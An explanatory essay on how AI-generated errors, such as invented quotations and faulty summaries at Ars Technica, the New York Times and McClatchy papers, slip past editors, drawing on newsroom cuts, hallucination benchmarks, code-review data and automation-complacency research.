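In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to the software engineer Scott Shambaugh that he had never said. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled* reproduces a statement by the reporter responsible, who covered AI for the site. He was ill and in a hurry, and tried to use an AI tool to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. When the tool refused, he pasted the blog post into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for quotations. He did not check them against the blog, and his co-author trusted him.

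Nothing in the draft would have made an editor suspect an error, although checking the quotations against a public blog post would have taken minutes. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) said that the site had covered the risks of relying on AI for years and had a written policy on them. The site has since banned its reporters from using AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source. The ban is probably a better remedy than telling editors to be more alert, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error.

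The *New York Times* made a similar mistake in a story about the Canadian prime minister. It quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as telling "turncoats" who had changed parties to resign their seats that night. An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech that the *Times* now quotes, he instead proposed letting constituents petition to remove such members.

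The *Times* published a correction more than two weeks later and blamed the reporter for not checking. According to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, that reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief. Few people at the *Times* probably knew more about Poilievre, and the invented remark may have got through partly because it resembled something he might have said. To catch it, an editor would have had to ask where the quotation came from, and evidently no one at the *Times* did so in time.

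The same column reports a case at the *Sacramento Bee*, where the reviewers were even better qualified. McClatchy, the newspaper's owner, uses an AI tool to rewrite its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, a rewritten story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman conflated different women's experiences. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, but missed the error. They knew the material, so the most likely explanation is again that they did not notice it, as in experiments where reviewers accept incorrect machine-generated text.

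McClatchy maintains that the article was factual and that an editor was only unsure which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The *Bee* removed the line without publishing a correction.

Authority, the last of the four conditions, seems to have been in question at the *Washington Post*. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* describes friction between the newsroom and the staff who developed the podcasts, some of whom saw the errors as a normal part of testing a new feature. A journalist who recognises a fictional quotation may still lack the authority to withdraw a product that another department runs.

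These cases don't fit well with the explanation that layoffs cause such errors. CNET, Ars Technica, the *Times* and the *Bee* still had editors, and at CNET and the *Bee* competent people had reviewed the text that contained the errors. More editors reading fluent drafts without the sources beside them would probably also have missed the Shambaugh and Poilievre quotations. However, the *Times* no longer had a copy desk to query the finished story.

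The cases are also weak evidence of how often editors succeed, because readers rarely hear about the errors that editors catch. One exception was at *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine whose editors delayed an issue in 2025 after a writer admitted that the people and places in a restaurant article were invented. The editors then found seven other commissioned articles that they strongly suspected AI had written. American spelling was one of the clues, and some of the writers gave false telephone numbers for people they claimed to have interviewed. Outlets with conscientious editors are also more likely to admit a mistake in print, so they may be overrepresented among known failures.

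### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the previous GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

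These rates do not mean that half of what a model writes is false, because they leave out the questions it gets right. The firm also publishes an overall score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With that score and the hallucination rate, one can work out how each model did on 100 questions:

| Model (October 2026) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
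| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | about 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | about 50 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon may be safer for a newsroom, even though it gave fewer correct answers. When a model declines to answer, the reporter can see the gap and fill it, but a confident wrong answer looks the same as a right one, so the editor has to catch it.

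Models have improved on this test. A year earlier, when the firm introduced it, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon scored 54, though on a revised set of questions. But newer models do not always guess less, since the hallucination rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to its successor and from Argon to Carbon.

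### Summaries of a supplied text

The test measures how models answer from memory, as they do when a reporter asks a chatbot for background facts. In 2025 someone at the Danish newspaper *Politiken* used a chatbot this way to write a fact box about an author, instead of using the paper's own tool, which draws on its archive. The box listed the wrong prizes and books, and nobody checked it. Most newsroom uses are safer because the model works from a text that the journalist supplies.

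The risk of error depends on the task. Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article* describes a test by a team led by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University. Most of the models tested wrote short summaries of local government meetings with almost no hallucinations, but they did badly at summarising scientific research.

In Hagar's experiment, 40% of the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini contained a hallucination, compared with 13% from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the passages it relies on. These percentages are rough because only one person judged the answers, and there were few of them. The citations probably also help editors, since they show which passage to check.

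Both tests date from 2025. Newer models that guess less from memory may also add less to a summary, but the October and November figures do not measure that. Errors still occurred in 2026. A tool introduced the mistake at the *Sacramento Bee* while rewriting a story it had been given. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reported that the *Daily Beast* had AI write 150-word summaries of news stories and that an error got through despite safeguards.

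At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a journalist used AI to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article. The article never reached the tool, which made up experts and quotations instead. Comparing the summary with the original would have exposed the problem at once, but the journalist evidently did not do this.

Publishers rarely disclose how many AI summaries they produce, so error rates are hard to calculate. The Washington Times (2025) counted at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had to remove AI summaries in the first three months of 2025, but the total number of summaries is unknown. Some newsrooms, including Norway's *Bergens Tidende*, report low error rates for AI work that people check. If one summary in 50 contains an error, an editor will on average read 49 accurate summaries for each one with an error, and will have to read them all with equal suspicion.

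## Fewer editors: less time and less knowledge for each story

An editor who reads 49 accurate summaries to find one faulty one needs time to do it. A publisher can reduce that time by cutting editors or by adding drafts:

minutes per draft = editors × minutes each editor spends checking ÷ drafts

Suppose four editors each spend five hours a day checking the newsroom's 60 daily drafts, which allows 20 minutes per draft. If two editors leave and AI doubles the number of drafts, each draft gets five minutes. In that time an editor can read a 600-word story twice, but can't compare it with the transcript of a council meeting.

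The formula doesn't account for what the editors know. When a newsroom loses its veteran editors, it can check less in the same five minutes because newcomers have to look up what the veterans remembered.

### Copy-desk cuts before AI

American newspapers cut their copy desks long before they had language models, so their experience might show the effect of losing editors separately from any effect of AI. According to Poynter (2013), daily papers had 10,676 copy editors in 2002 and 5,675 in 2012, a fall of 47%, though the count included layout editors and online producers. The number of reporters fell by 26%, so the average copy editor had to read the work of about 40% more reporters.

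At the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, buyouts and layoffs cut the number of copy editors from more than 40 to about 21. Between 40 and 50 staff members could post directly to the paper's website, often without anyone else reading their work first. American Journalism Review describes one editor reworking the homepage headlines on a laptop before dawn.

People who handled readers' complaints generally thought that accuracy had suffered. The *Washington Post* went from about 75 full-time copy editors in early 2005 to 43 in mid-2008, and its ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, wrote that the paper was printing more errors. His counterpart at the *Orlando Sentinel* had reached the same conclusion after cuts there in 2007, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009). NewsLab reported that Alexander blamed copy editors' new online duties, such as making stories easier for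 search engines to find, more than the cuts. Both leave less time to check each story.

A few regional newspapers tried to do without separate copy desks in the mid-1990s, moving copy editors onto reporting or production teams, partly to save money. John Russial, writing for Poynter (2017), recalled that too many mistakes got into print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon started to rebuild their desks. A reversal by managers who wanted the change is better evidence against it than complaints from people who lost their jobs. But Russial had criticised the change at the time, and he gives no figures.

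The closest thing to a measurement is a 2016 study by Justin Martin and Ralph Martins, summarised by the American Press Institute. They counted the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after outsourcing their copy-editing. Four of the papers outsourced it to their parent company, and the *Toronto Star* used an outside firm. Corrections rose at the Raleigh *News & Observer*, fell at the *Daily Press* in Newport News, and stayed about the same at the other three. Across all five papers, corrections of numerical errors fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of wrong times and dates rose from 151 to 178.

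These newspapers still had copy editors, but they now worked elsewhere. The study therefore tests the effect of local knowledge better than the effect of staff numbers. It found no consistent harm from giving stories to editors who probably knew the area less well.

The study also relies on corrections. Newspapers print them for only a small share of their mistakes, and that share can change enough to distort comparisons. The *New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004, and Slate suspected that the number rose because the paper had made it easier for readers to report errors. The share can also fall. Maier recounted that Alexander discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests at the *Post*, a few of them from 2004. A newspaper without enough staff to handle complaints may print fewer corrections while making more mistakes.

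The *New York Times* would have been a good place to measure the effect. In 2017 it cut its copy editors from 109 to fifty-some, according to The Outline's *The revolution will not be proofread* (2017). Dean Baquet, the executive editor, still wanted more than one person to read each story, but not three or four, and planned to spend the savings on reporters and other journalists. Reporters warned in a letter that the change would make the paper "sloppier, more error-prone."

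Nobody seems to have published a count of errors from before and after the cuts, so we don't know who was right. Someone could have found out by using Maier's method and asking sources to check stories from 2016 and 2018. Cutting copy editors probably lets more errors through, but the only evidence is what people at several papers observed, and there is no good estimate of how many more.

### McClatchy adds drafts

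McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, first gave its editors more to check and then laid some of them off. In early 2026 it introduced the "content scaling agent", the tool behind the *Sacramento Bee*'s error about the congressman. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* explains how it works. An editor enters links to one or more published stories and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, then writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words. It can also produce a bullet-point summary, a video script or an explainer designed to do well on Google.

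The *Miami Herald*, for example, published a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later it ran a 212-word summary. Eric Nelson, a vice president of local news, told staff at a meeting in March, "We need more stories and we need more inventory."

CJR describes the required review, in which reporters compare the tool's text with their own reporting material, as a new layer of work. In an email to the *Bee*'s union, the company's negotiator argued that the tool gives journalists more time for original reporting because they no longer have to write alternative versions by hand. But reporters probably wrote few second versions of stories about supermarket scales, so the tool probably saves them little time this way.

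On March 27, 31 of the 35 members of the *Bee*'s union told management they would withhold their bylines from the tool's articles, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The *Bee*'s executive editor agreed not to use their names. At other papers, McClatchy's policy was to keep a reporter's byline unless the union contract let the reporter remove it. In April, unions at the *Bee*, the *Herald* and the *Kansas City Star* filed grievances because the company had not given them the notice their contracts required.

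A reporter with a byline on an article has a reason to read it closely and is the person most likely to notice a mistake in it. When an editor's name replaces the reporter's, responsibility moves to someone who did not do the interviews and has other stories to edit. Ariane Lange, vice chair of the *Bee*'s union, told TheWrap that she and her colleagues feared editors would be overburdened. But keeping reporters involved does not guarantee that mistakes are caught, since those at the *Bee* missed the error about the congressman.

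Another McClatchy tool, called curations, combines summaries of a newspaper's own stories into a list, and it caused an error that a reporter could easily have caught. A brewery in Boise announced in January that it would close, then in February that it would stay open, and the *Idaho Statesman* reported both correctly. In June the *Statesman* published an AI-written list that wrongly described the brewery as closing. The co-owner told The Stranger that sales had since been down 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and that people still called at least once a week to ask whether the brewery was open.

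Editors usually review these lists, but the reporters whose stories the lists summarise typically do not see them before publication. Anyone who had written or remembered the February story would have recognised the mistake. An editor who did neither would have had to search the archive for every business on the list. Union members who reviewed dozens of the lists found errors in many of them, though they were in contract negotiations over AI and had a reason to look hard for errors.

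### McClatchy cuts editors

In July 2026, McClatchy's journalists in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that bars the company from using AI to replace staff and from disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes. Under the *Bee*'s contract, introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Lange told Columbia Journalism Review that the word "directly" leaves the company a lot of leeway (*McClatchy's post-layoff future*, 2026).

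On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications. The union said this was 40% of its members at the company, while *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) put it at about 30%. Neither figure includes managers or staff at papers without a union. The *Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

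The *Statesman* had 4.5 reporters for each editor before the layoffs and eight afterwards. If the remaining reporters each file as many stories as before, the one remaining editor has 44% less time for each story, and even less if the editor also has to read AI-written text.

The cuts did not reduce editing time at every paper. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania lost three of its five news reporters but kept a managing editor and a visuals editor, so its editors should have fewer local stories to read. They could read each one more carefully, unless the company makes up for the missing stories with AI versions that they also have to check.

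Newsrooms also find it harder to keep knowledge when they cut staff. The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) lists what each newsroom lost. Tacoma no longer has a dedicated reporter for city hall or local schools. The *Charlotte Observer* lost its only data reporter, who had helped the whole newsroom with numbers and charts. The *Bradenton Herald* in Florida lost a photojournalist with 27 years in the community and now has one editor and two reporters. The union compiled the list to show the harm the company was doing, but the claims are about specific jobs, so McClatchy could easily refute them if they were false.

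These people helped check stories, though none were copy editors. An editor who doubted a school budget figure could ask the education reporter, who might answer in a minute. Without that reporter, the editor has to find and understand the budget or leave the figure unchecked.

### Did AI cause the layoffs?

McClatchy gave other reasons for the layoffs. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, wrote to staff that the company had maintained its investment in local reporters for five years but could not continue where subscribers' interest did not support it. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that management said consumer revenue had fallen by 41% while spending on local news stayed flat. An anonymous person close to the decision told the *New York Times* that the layoffs were about "business performance in some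 areas," not AI.

Mills Rodrigo reports that the company also told the union in Idaho that inability to pay wages was not the reason. This does not necessarily contradict the memo. American employers who say in bargaining that they cannot pay may have to show the union their financial records, so they have good reason not to say it even when revenue is falling.

On November 6, McClatchy executives presented staff with a plan to put AI at the centre of the business. Keierleber (2026) obtained a recording of the meeting for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. The executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and unique visitors to its websites by 39%. Under "Project Catalyst", AI agents would take over repeated tasks throughout the company. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said the project would automate core and non-core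 functions and provide cash "to keep the business afloat." The company is also launching four lifestyle websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content.

Judging by the figures, lost revenue explains the editors' layoffs at least as well as AI does, even though the layoffs came after an AI tool and before an AI plan. In that case, AI is filling part of the gap the editors left. A chain that loses a sixth of its digital subscribers in a year would probably cut staff even without language models, as American newspapers did from 2002 to 2012. AI may also have contributed to the cuts from outside the company, since many publishers blame AI answers in search results for their falling traffic.

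Isolating the effect of McClatchy's own AI would require comparing McClatchy with a chain that lost as much revenue but used no AI. That chain would have laid off editors too, but it would also have laid off reporters. Fewer reporters write fewer stories, so the remaining editors would have regained some of the time they had lost for each story. With McClatchy's content scaling agent, fewer reporters does not necessarily mean fewer drafts. Suppose eight reporters file one story each a day, and the tool makes two more versions of each. Their one editor then has 24 texts to check instead of eight. Each new version takes less time to check than a new story, because the editor already knows the original, but it can introduce new errors.

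If lost revenue did cause the layoffs, banning the tool would not bring back any editors, but it would give those who remain more time for each story. If the company had used AI only to transcribe interviews or sort press releases, editors might have gained time. The effect on error-catching depends on whether the AI produces more text for editors to read. No one seems to have counted errors at McClatchy's papers before and after September, so the effect on readers can still only be inferred.

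### MSN and Quartz

Microsoft came closer to replacing editors outright. Its MSN website republishes stories from other outlets, and contract journalists used to choose the stories, edit the headlines and select pictures. In May 2020 the *Guardian* reported that Microsoft was ending the contracts of about 27 of these journalists in Britain and giving the work to software. Dozens of people in the United States lost similar jobs.

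About a week later, an early version of the software chose the wrong photograph for a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experiences of racism. The photograph showed Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of Thirlwall's band, Little Mix. Microsoft told the *Guardian* that it had been testing a feature that chose an alternative picture from the original article. An editor who knew the band would have seen the mistake at a glance, but the headline was accurate and the photograph was genuine, so an editor who did not know the band might have approved the page.

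The mistake became well known because it illustrated the risk so well, but it is weak evidence that MSN became less accurate. Thirlwall complained that people confused the two women all the time, so an editor could have made the same error. A fair test would compare how often the editors and the software chose the wrong picture, but no such figures appear to exist.

At the business site Quartz, the main change is the number of stories per person. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one writer, apparently using AI heavily, published at least 52 articles on October 8. In an eight-hour day, that leaves just over nine minutes per article to choose the subject, prompt the AI, check the draft and publish it.

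Waugh estimated the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day. At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical reading speed, one person could read all of it in less than an hour and a half, so Quartz could truthfully claim that a person reviews everything. But comparing all 52 articles with their sources would take 13 hours, at 15 minutes each. The subjects that day ranged from dog breeds to AI drug research and the stock market, so the writer could hardly make up for the lack of time with specialist knowledge.

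Most of the articles are rewrites of material from elsewhere, so they are easier to check than original reporting. Another person or a program may also check them before publication. This writer's output leaves little time for checking, but one would need to audit the articles to know how many contain errors.

### A software company that doubled its output

Editors at other newsrooms report a similar strain. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, told the Reuters Institute that Yle's middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work and responsibility for story quality when she had to ask them to oversee AI as well. But newsrooms rarely record who read a draft or how closely. Software companies keep such records because developers submit each code change for review, and the system stores the comments and approvals.

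*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study a company whose chief technology officer had told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and about 196,000 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of changes tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

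The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. For every 100 changes the company had handled before the order, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
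| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, yet the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers could give close attention to only a fixed number of changes and approved the rest. However, a reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems.

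Developers elsewhere also report having more to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 78% said more changes needed review since AI-written changes became common in their projects.

The code did not get visibly worse despite the thinner human review. The share of changes that developers undid after the company had accepted them, usually because they caused a problem, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company tripled its volume without a loss of quality on a measure comparable to a newspaper's rate of corrections. This is the best evidence here for a publisher who wants to produce more with relatively fewer reviewers.

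The number of reverts still rose, by about 40% per developer at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, because there were so many more changes. He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, and doesn't capture code gradually becoming harder to maintain. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out other harms. The data cannot show whether quality held up because the AI wrote better code, because the AI reviewers caught the errors, or because the human reviewers had never caught many.

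### Whether the result carries over to news

Software developers write automated tests that run the code and compare its output with the correct answer. Journalism mostly lacks such a check. If a program should add 20% tax to a price of £100, a test can confirm that it returns £120, even if no one has read the code. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, but they run the same way on every change.

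An editor cannot test the sentence "the brewery is closing" by running it, as a programmer can test code. The sentence is grammatical, names a real business and agrees with a story that the *Statesman* published in January. A program could have compared it with the February story if it had searched the archive and given the later report precedence. Rules for share prices and dates, like those that would have caught the Netflix and earthquake errors, are the closest equivalent to software tests, and they work because the story consists of data. No comparable check exists for an invented quotation from an interview unless the newsroom keeps a recording.

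People are also more likely to notice faulty code after release than a false sentence in a published news story. A payment page that stops working brings complaints within minutes, and the company loses money until someone repairs it. A false sentence causes the publisher no such trouble, and Maier found that few people report one. A newsroom could triple its output, see no rise in its rate of corrections, and still be publishing a larger share of false stories. A flat rate of reverts is therefore better evidence of steady quality than a flat rate of corrections.

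Errors are also harder to repair fully in journalism than in software. When a developer reverts a change, the program usually works as it did before, but a correction does not reach everyone who read the original story. The brewery was still taking calls from people who thought it had closed.

The findings on reviewers probably carry over to editors better, because they do not depend on tests. When their workload doubled, developers commented on no more changes than before and approved more without comment. Editors might well do the same, and no one could tell from the published story. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

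Newsrooms could make the same choice deliberately rather than under deadline pressure. The *Sacramento Bee*'s AI-written evening roundups have sometimes mixed up the days of the week, an annoying error that does little harm. An editor with only five minutes in total would do better to publish the roundups unread and spend the time on an article about sexual assault allegations.

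## Out-of-the-loop performance: why people who only monitor notice less

Extra minutes for each story help only if editors spend them looking for mistakes. Research on pilots and plant operators suggests that people look less hard once a machine does the work and they only watch it. As a result, they respond to failures more slowly and less well than people who do the task themselves, which is called out-of-the-loop performance.

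Researchers sometimes count lost skill as part of the out-of-the-loop effect, but the two problems develop differently. Deskilling comes from a long period without practice, whereas the out-of-the-loop effect can set in within a single session, even in a skilled editor. The editor still has the capacity to catch errors but isn't using it, and the effect should end when they take the job back.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether people can still do a job well after software has temporarily done it for them. Eighteen young adults steered, watched gauges and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation. Software repeatedly took over one of these jobs for ten minutes and then handed it back. While the software did the job, the participants were supposed to note any odd behaviour, and they later reported between 25% and 50% of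 it, depending on the job. After taking the job back, they did it about as well as before. Some of their other work had improved while the software was helping, which is the benefit publishers hope to get from AI. But only six people tried each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why monitoring is so hard. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. They then keep the operator for whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching for failures and taking over when one happens. The argument goes roughly like this:

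1. The person stays on to notice and correct the machine's rare failures.
2. That takes sustained attention and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing.
3. People get both mainly by running the process themselves.
4. The machine now runs it.

People who only monitor an automated plant therefore lack the sustained attention and the current understanding of the plant that their job still requires. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over has no time for that.

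Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, an editor can tick a box confirming that a summary is accurate without taking in what it says. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. Language models don't fail obviously, because their errors are plausible.

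The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Copy editors have always checked stories they did not write, and newspapers valued them partly because they had not been involved in the reporting. If monitoring made people inattentive, copy desks would not have worked.

Checking AI copy may differ from checking a reporter's copy in two ways. Reporters' copy usually needed some fixing, so a copy editor had a reason to read every paragraph closely, whereas AI copy can run for pages without needing a change. The copy editor could also ask the reporter, who had been in the loop. When AI writes the draft and the reporter only approves it, both the reporter and the copy editor are monitoring.

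### Steady software and missed faults

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system (software that makes or recommends decisions) and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) went with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. In a newsroom, someone who reads an AI summary of a council report can accept its selection of what matters, which they would have to decide themselves if they summarised the report by hand.

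But the slowness they found is a poor guide to whether people notice a failure at all, which Parasuraman's team measured in a second experiment with the flight simulation. Twenty-four adults steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and when the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to catch it. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and 9 for others. For the rest of the participants, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

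People using software whose reliability kept changing soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those using software with steady reliability caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards. Both groups had the skill, since they had caught faults at similarly high rates when they watched the gauges without help. Surprisingly, steady software reduced attention as much when it missed seven faults as when it missed two. People seem to have formed an early opinion of the software and stopped revising it.

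In the last 20 minutes the software stopped catching anything. The people who had used the steady version improved but never caught up. This seems to conflict with the idea that the effect ends as soon as people are back in charge, though they may not have realised they were in charge.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability stayed constant. Detection suffered only when they had other work to do. An editor who approves AI summaries between writing headlines and answering reporters is in the position that led to missed failures. Someone whose whole job is to check AI copy may be much less affected, at least during a 30-minute session.

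### Rare errors are easier to miss

Errors in AI drafts may be rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. In experiments on visual search, people look at a series of pictures and say whether each contains a target. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found that people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

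Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target and pressed "no" out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no key | Tools missed, with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

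With the key, the difference between 2% and 50% was no longer statistically significant. Much of the problem was therefore haste, which a second chance fixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several other remedies that failed, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Brief bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but they also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

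Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. People whose minds had wandered also took longer over pictures without a target. A newsroom that logs how long editors keep each AI draft open could therefore mistake mind wandering for careful reading.

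The evidence is mixed on whether trained people are immune to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, but Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect.

The rarest targets in this research come from an airport-security game. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from it. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Frequently finding other illegal items did not keep players alert to the rare ones. That weakens the idea that routine fixes keep a copy editor alert. An editor who tidies a clumsy phrase in every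 AI summary might still miss the one that includes an invented expert.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Looking for a T is very different from reading a document. Dell'Acqua used a task closer to reading in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters decided whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to interview, and Dell'Acqua checked their decisions against the candidates' scores in an international test. Some recruiters had no help. The others had advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate their AI was.

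Dell'Acqua theorizes that people weigh the effort of checking against the chance that the machine is wrong. When the advice is good enough, checking is no longer worth the effort, so people let the machine's remaining mistakes through. In this theory, inattention is a fairly sensible choice, whereas Bainbridge described a limit that even motivated people run into.

Recruiters with no AI or with the 85% AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds. So the weaker AI led recruiters to take extra care, and the better AI left their pace about the same as if they had worked alone. Recruiters followed the better AI's advice about 74% of the time and the weaker AI's about 53% of the time.

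These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters caught. Each decision was yes or no, so anyone who overruled wrong advice was right. With the better AI, the recruiters were right in about 74.4% of cases and followed the advice in 73.9%. The difference between those two numbers equals the wrong advice they overruled minus the wrong advice they followed. It is close to zero, so they must have overruled about half of the wrong advice. The same calculation for the weaker AI, with 75.4% right and 53.1% followed, gives a much higher share:

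| Per 100 applications | 85% AI | 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from the AI | 15 | 25 |
| Wrong advice that recruiters overruled | about 8 | about 24 |
| Right advice that recruiters overruled | about 18 | about 23 |

A catch rate of 24 mistakes out of 25 looks too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own. The AI's accuracy is known only approximately, and a small change in that figure would change the estimate. Still, the gap is wide and in the direction that Dell'Acqua's theory predicts.

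The recruiters' final decisions hardly differed, because they also overruled a lot of good advice. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time spent. He also points out that the instructions described the better AI more favorably, so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the AI's accuracy did.

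Collins concludes that the firm should have removed the recruiters, because the better AI was right 85% of the time alone and the recruiters lowered that to 74%. He is probably right about this task. But the recruiters could only guess at mathematical ability from a CV, while an editor with the source open can tell whether a summary matches it. An editor who works from the draft alone is closer to the recruiters' position, and might also change sentences that were correct.

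### Supervising agents

Supervising a current AI agent takes more work than checking a single recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent carries out many steps and occasionally stops to ask permission. To judge a request, the user has to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step could damage. The record of all this grows faster than most people can read it. After enough routine requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

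Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. The newsroom equivalent would be an editor who reads the outline of an AI-written explainer and skims the rest.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own accounts, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens. The developers approved more code without comment as their workload doubled, which is consistent with the out-of-the-loop effect, but they were also short of time. If the effect was partly responsible, some of the inattention would have remained even if the company had hired enough reviewers.

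### One error in ten, and one in a thousand

Suppose an editor approves 30 AI summaries a day. If one in ten needs correction, the editor sees three faulty ones a day and has good reason to expect more. If one in a thousand does, the editor sees one about every 33 working days.

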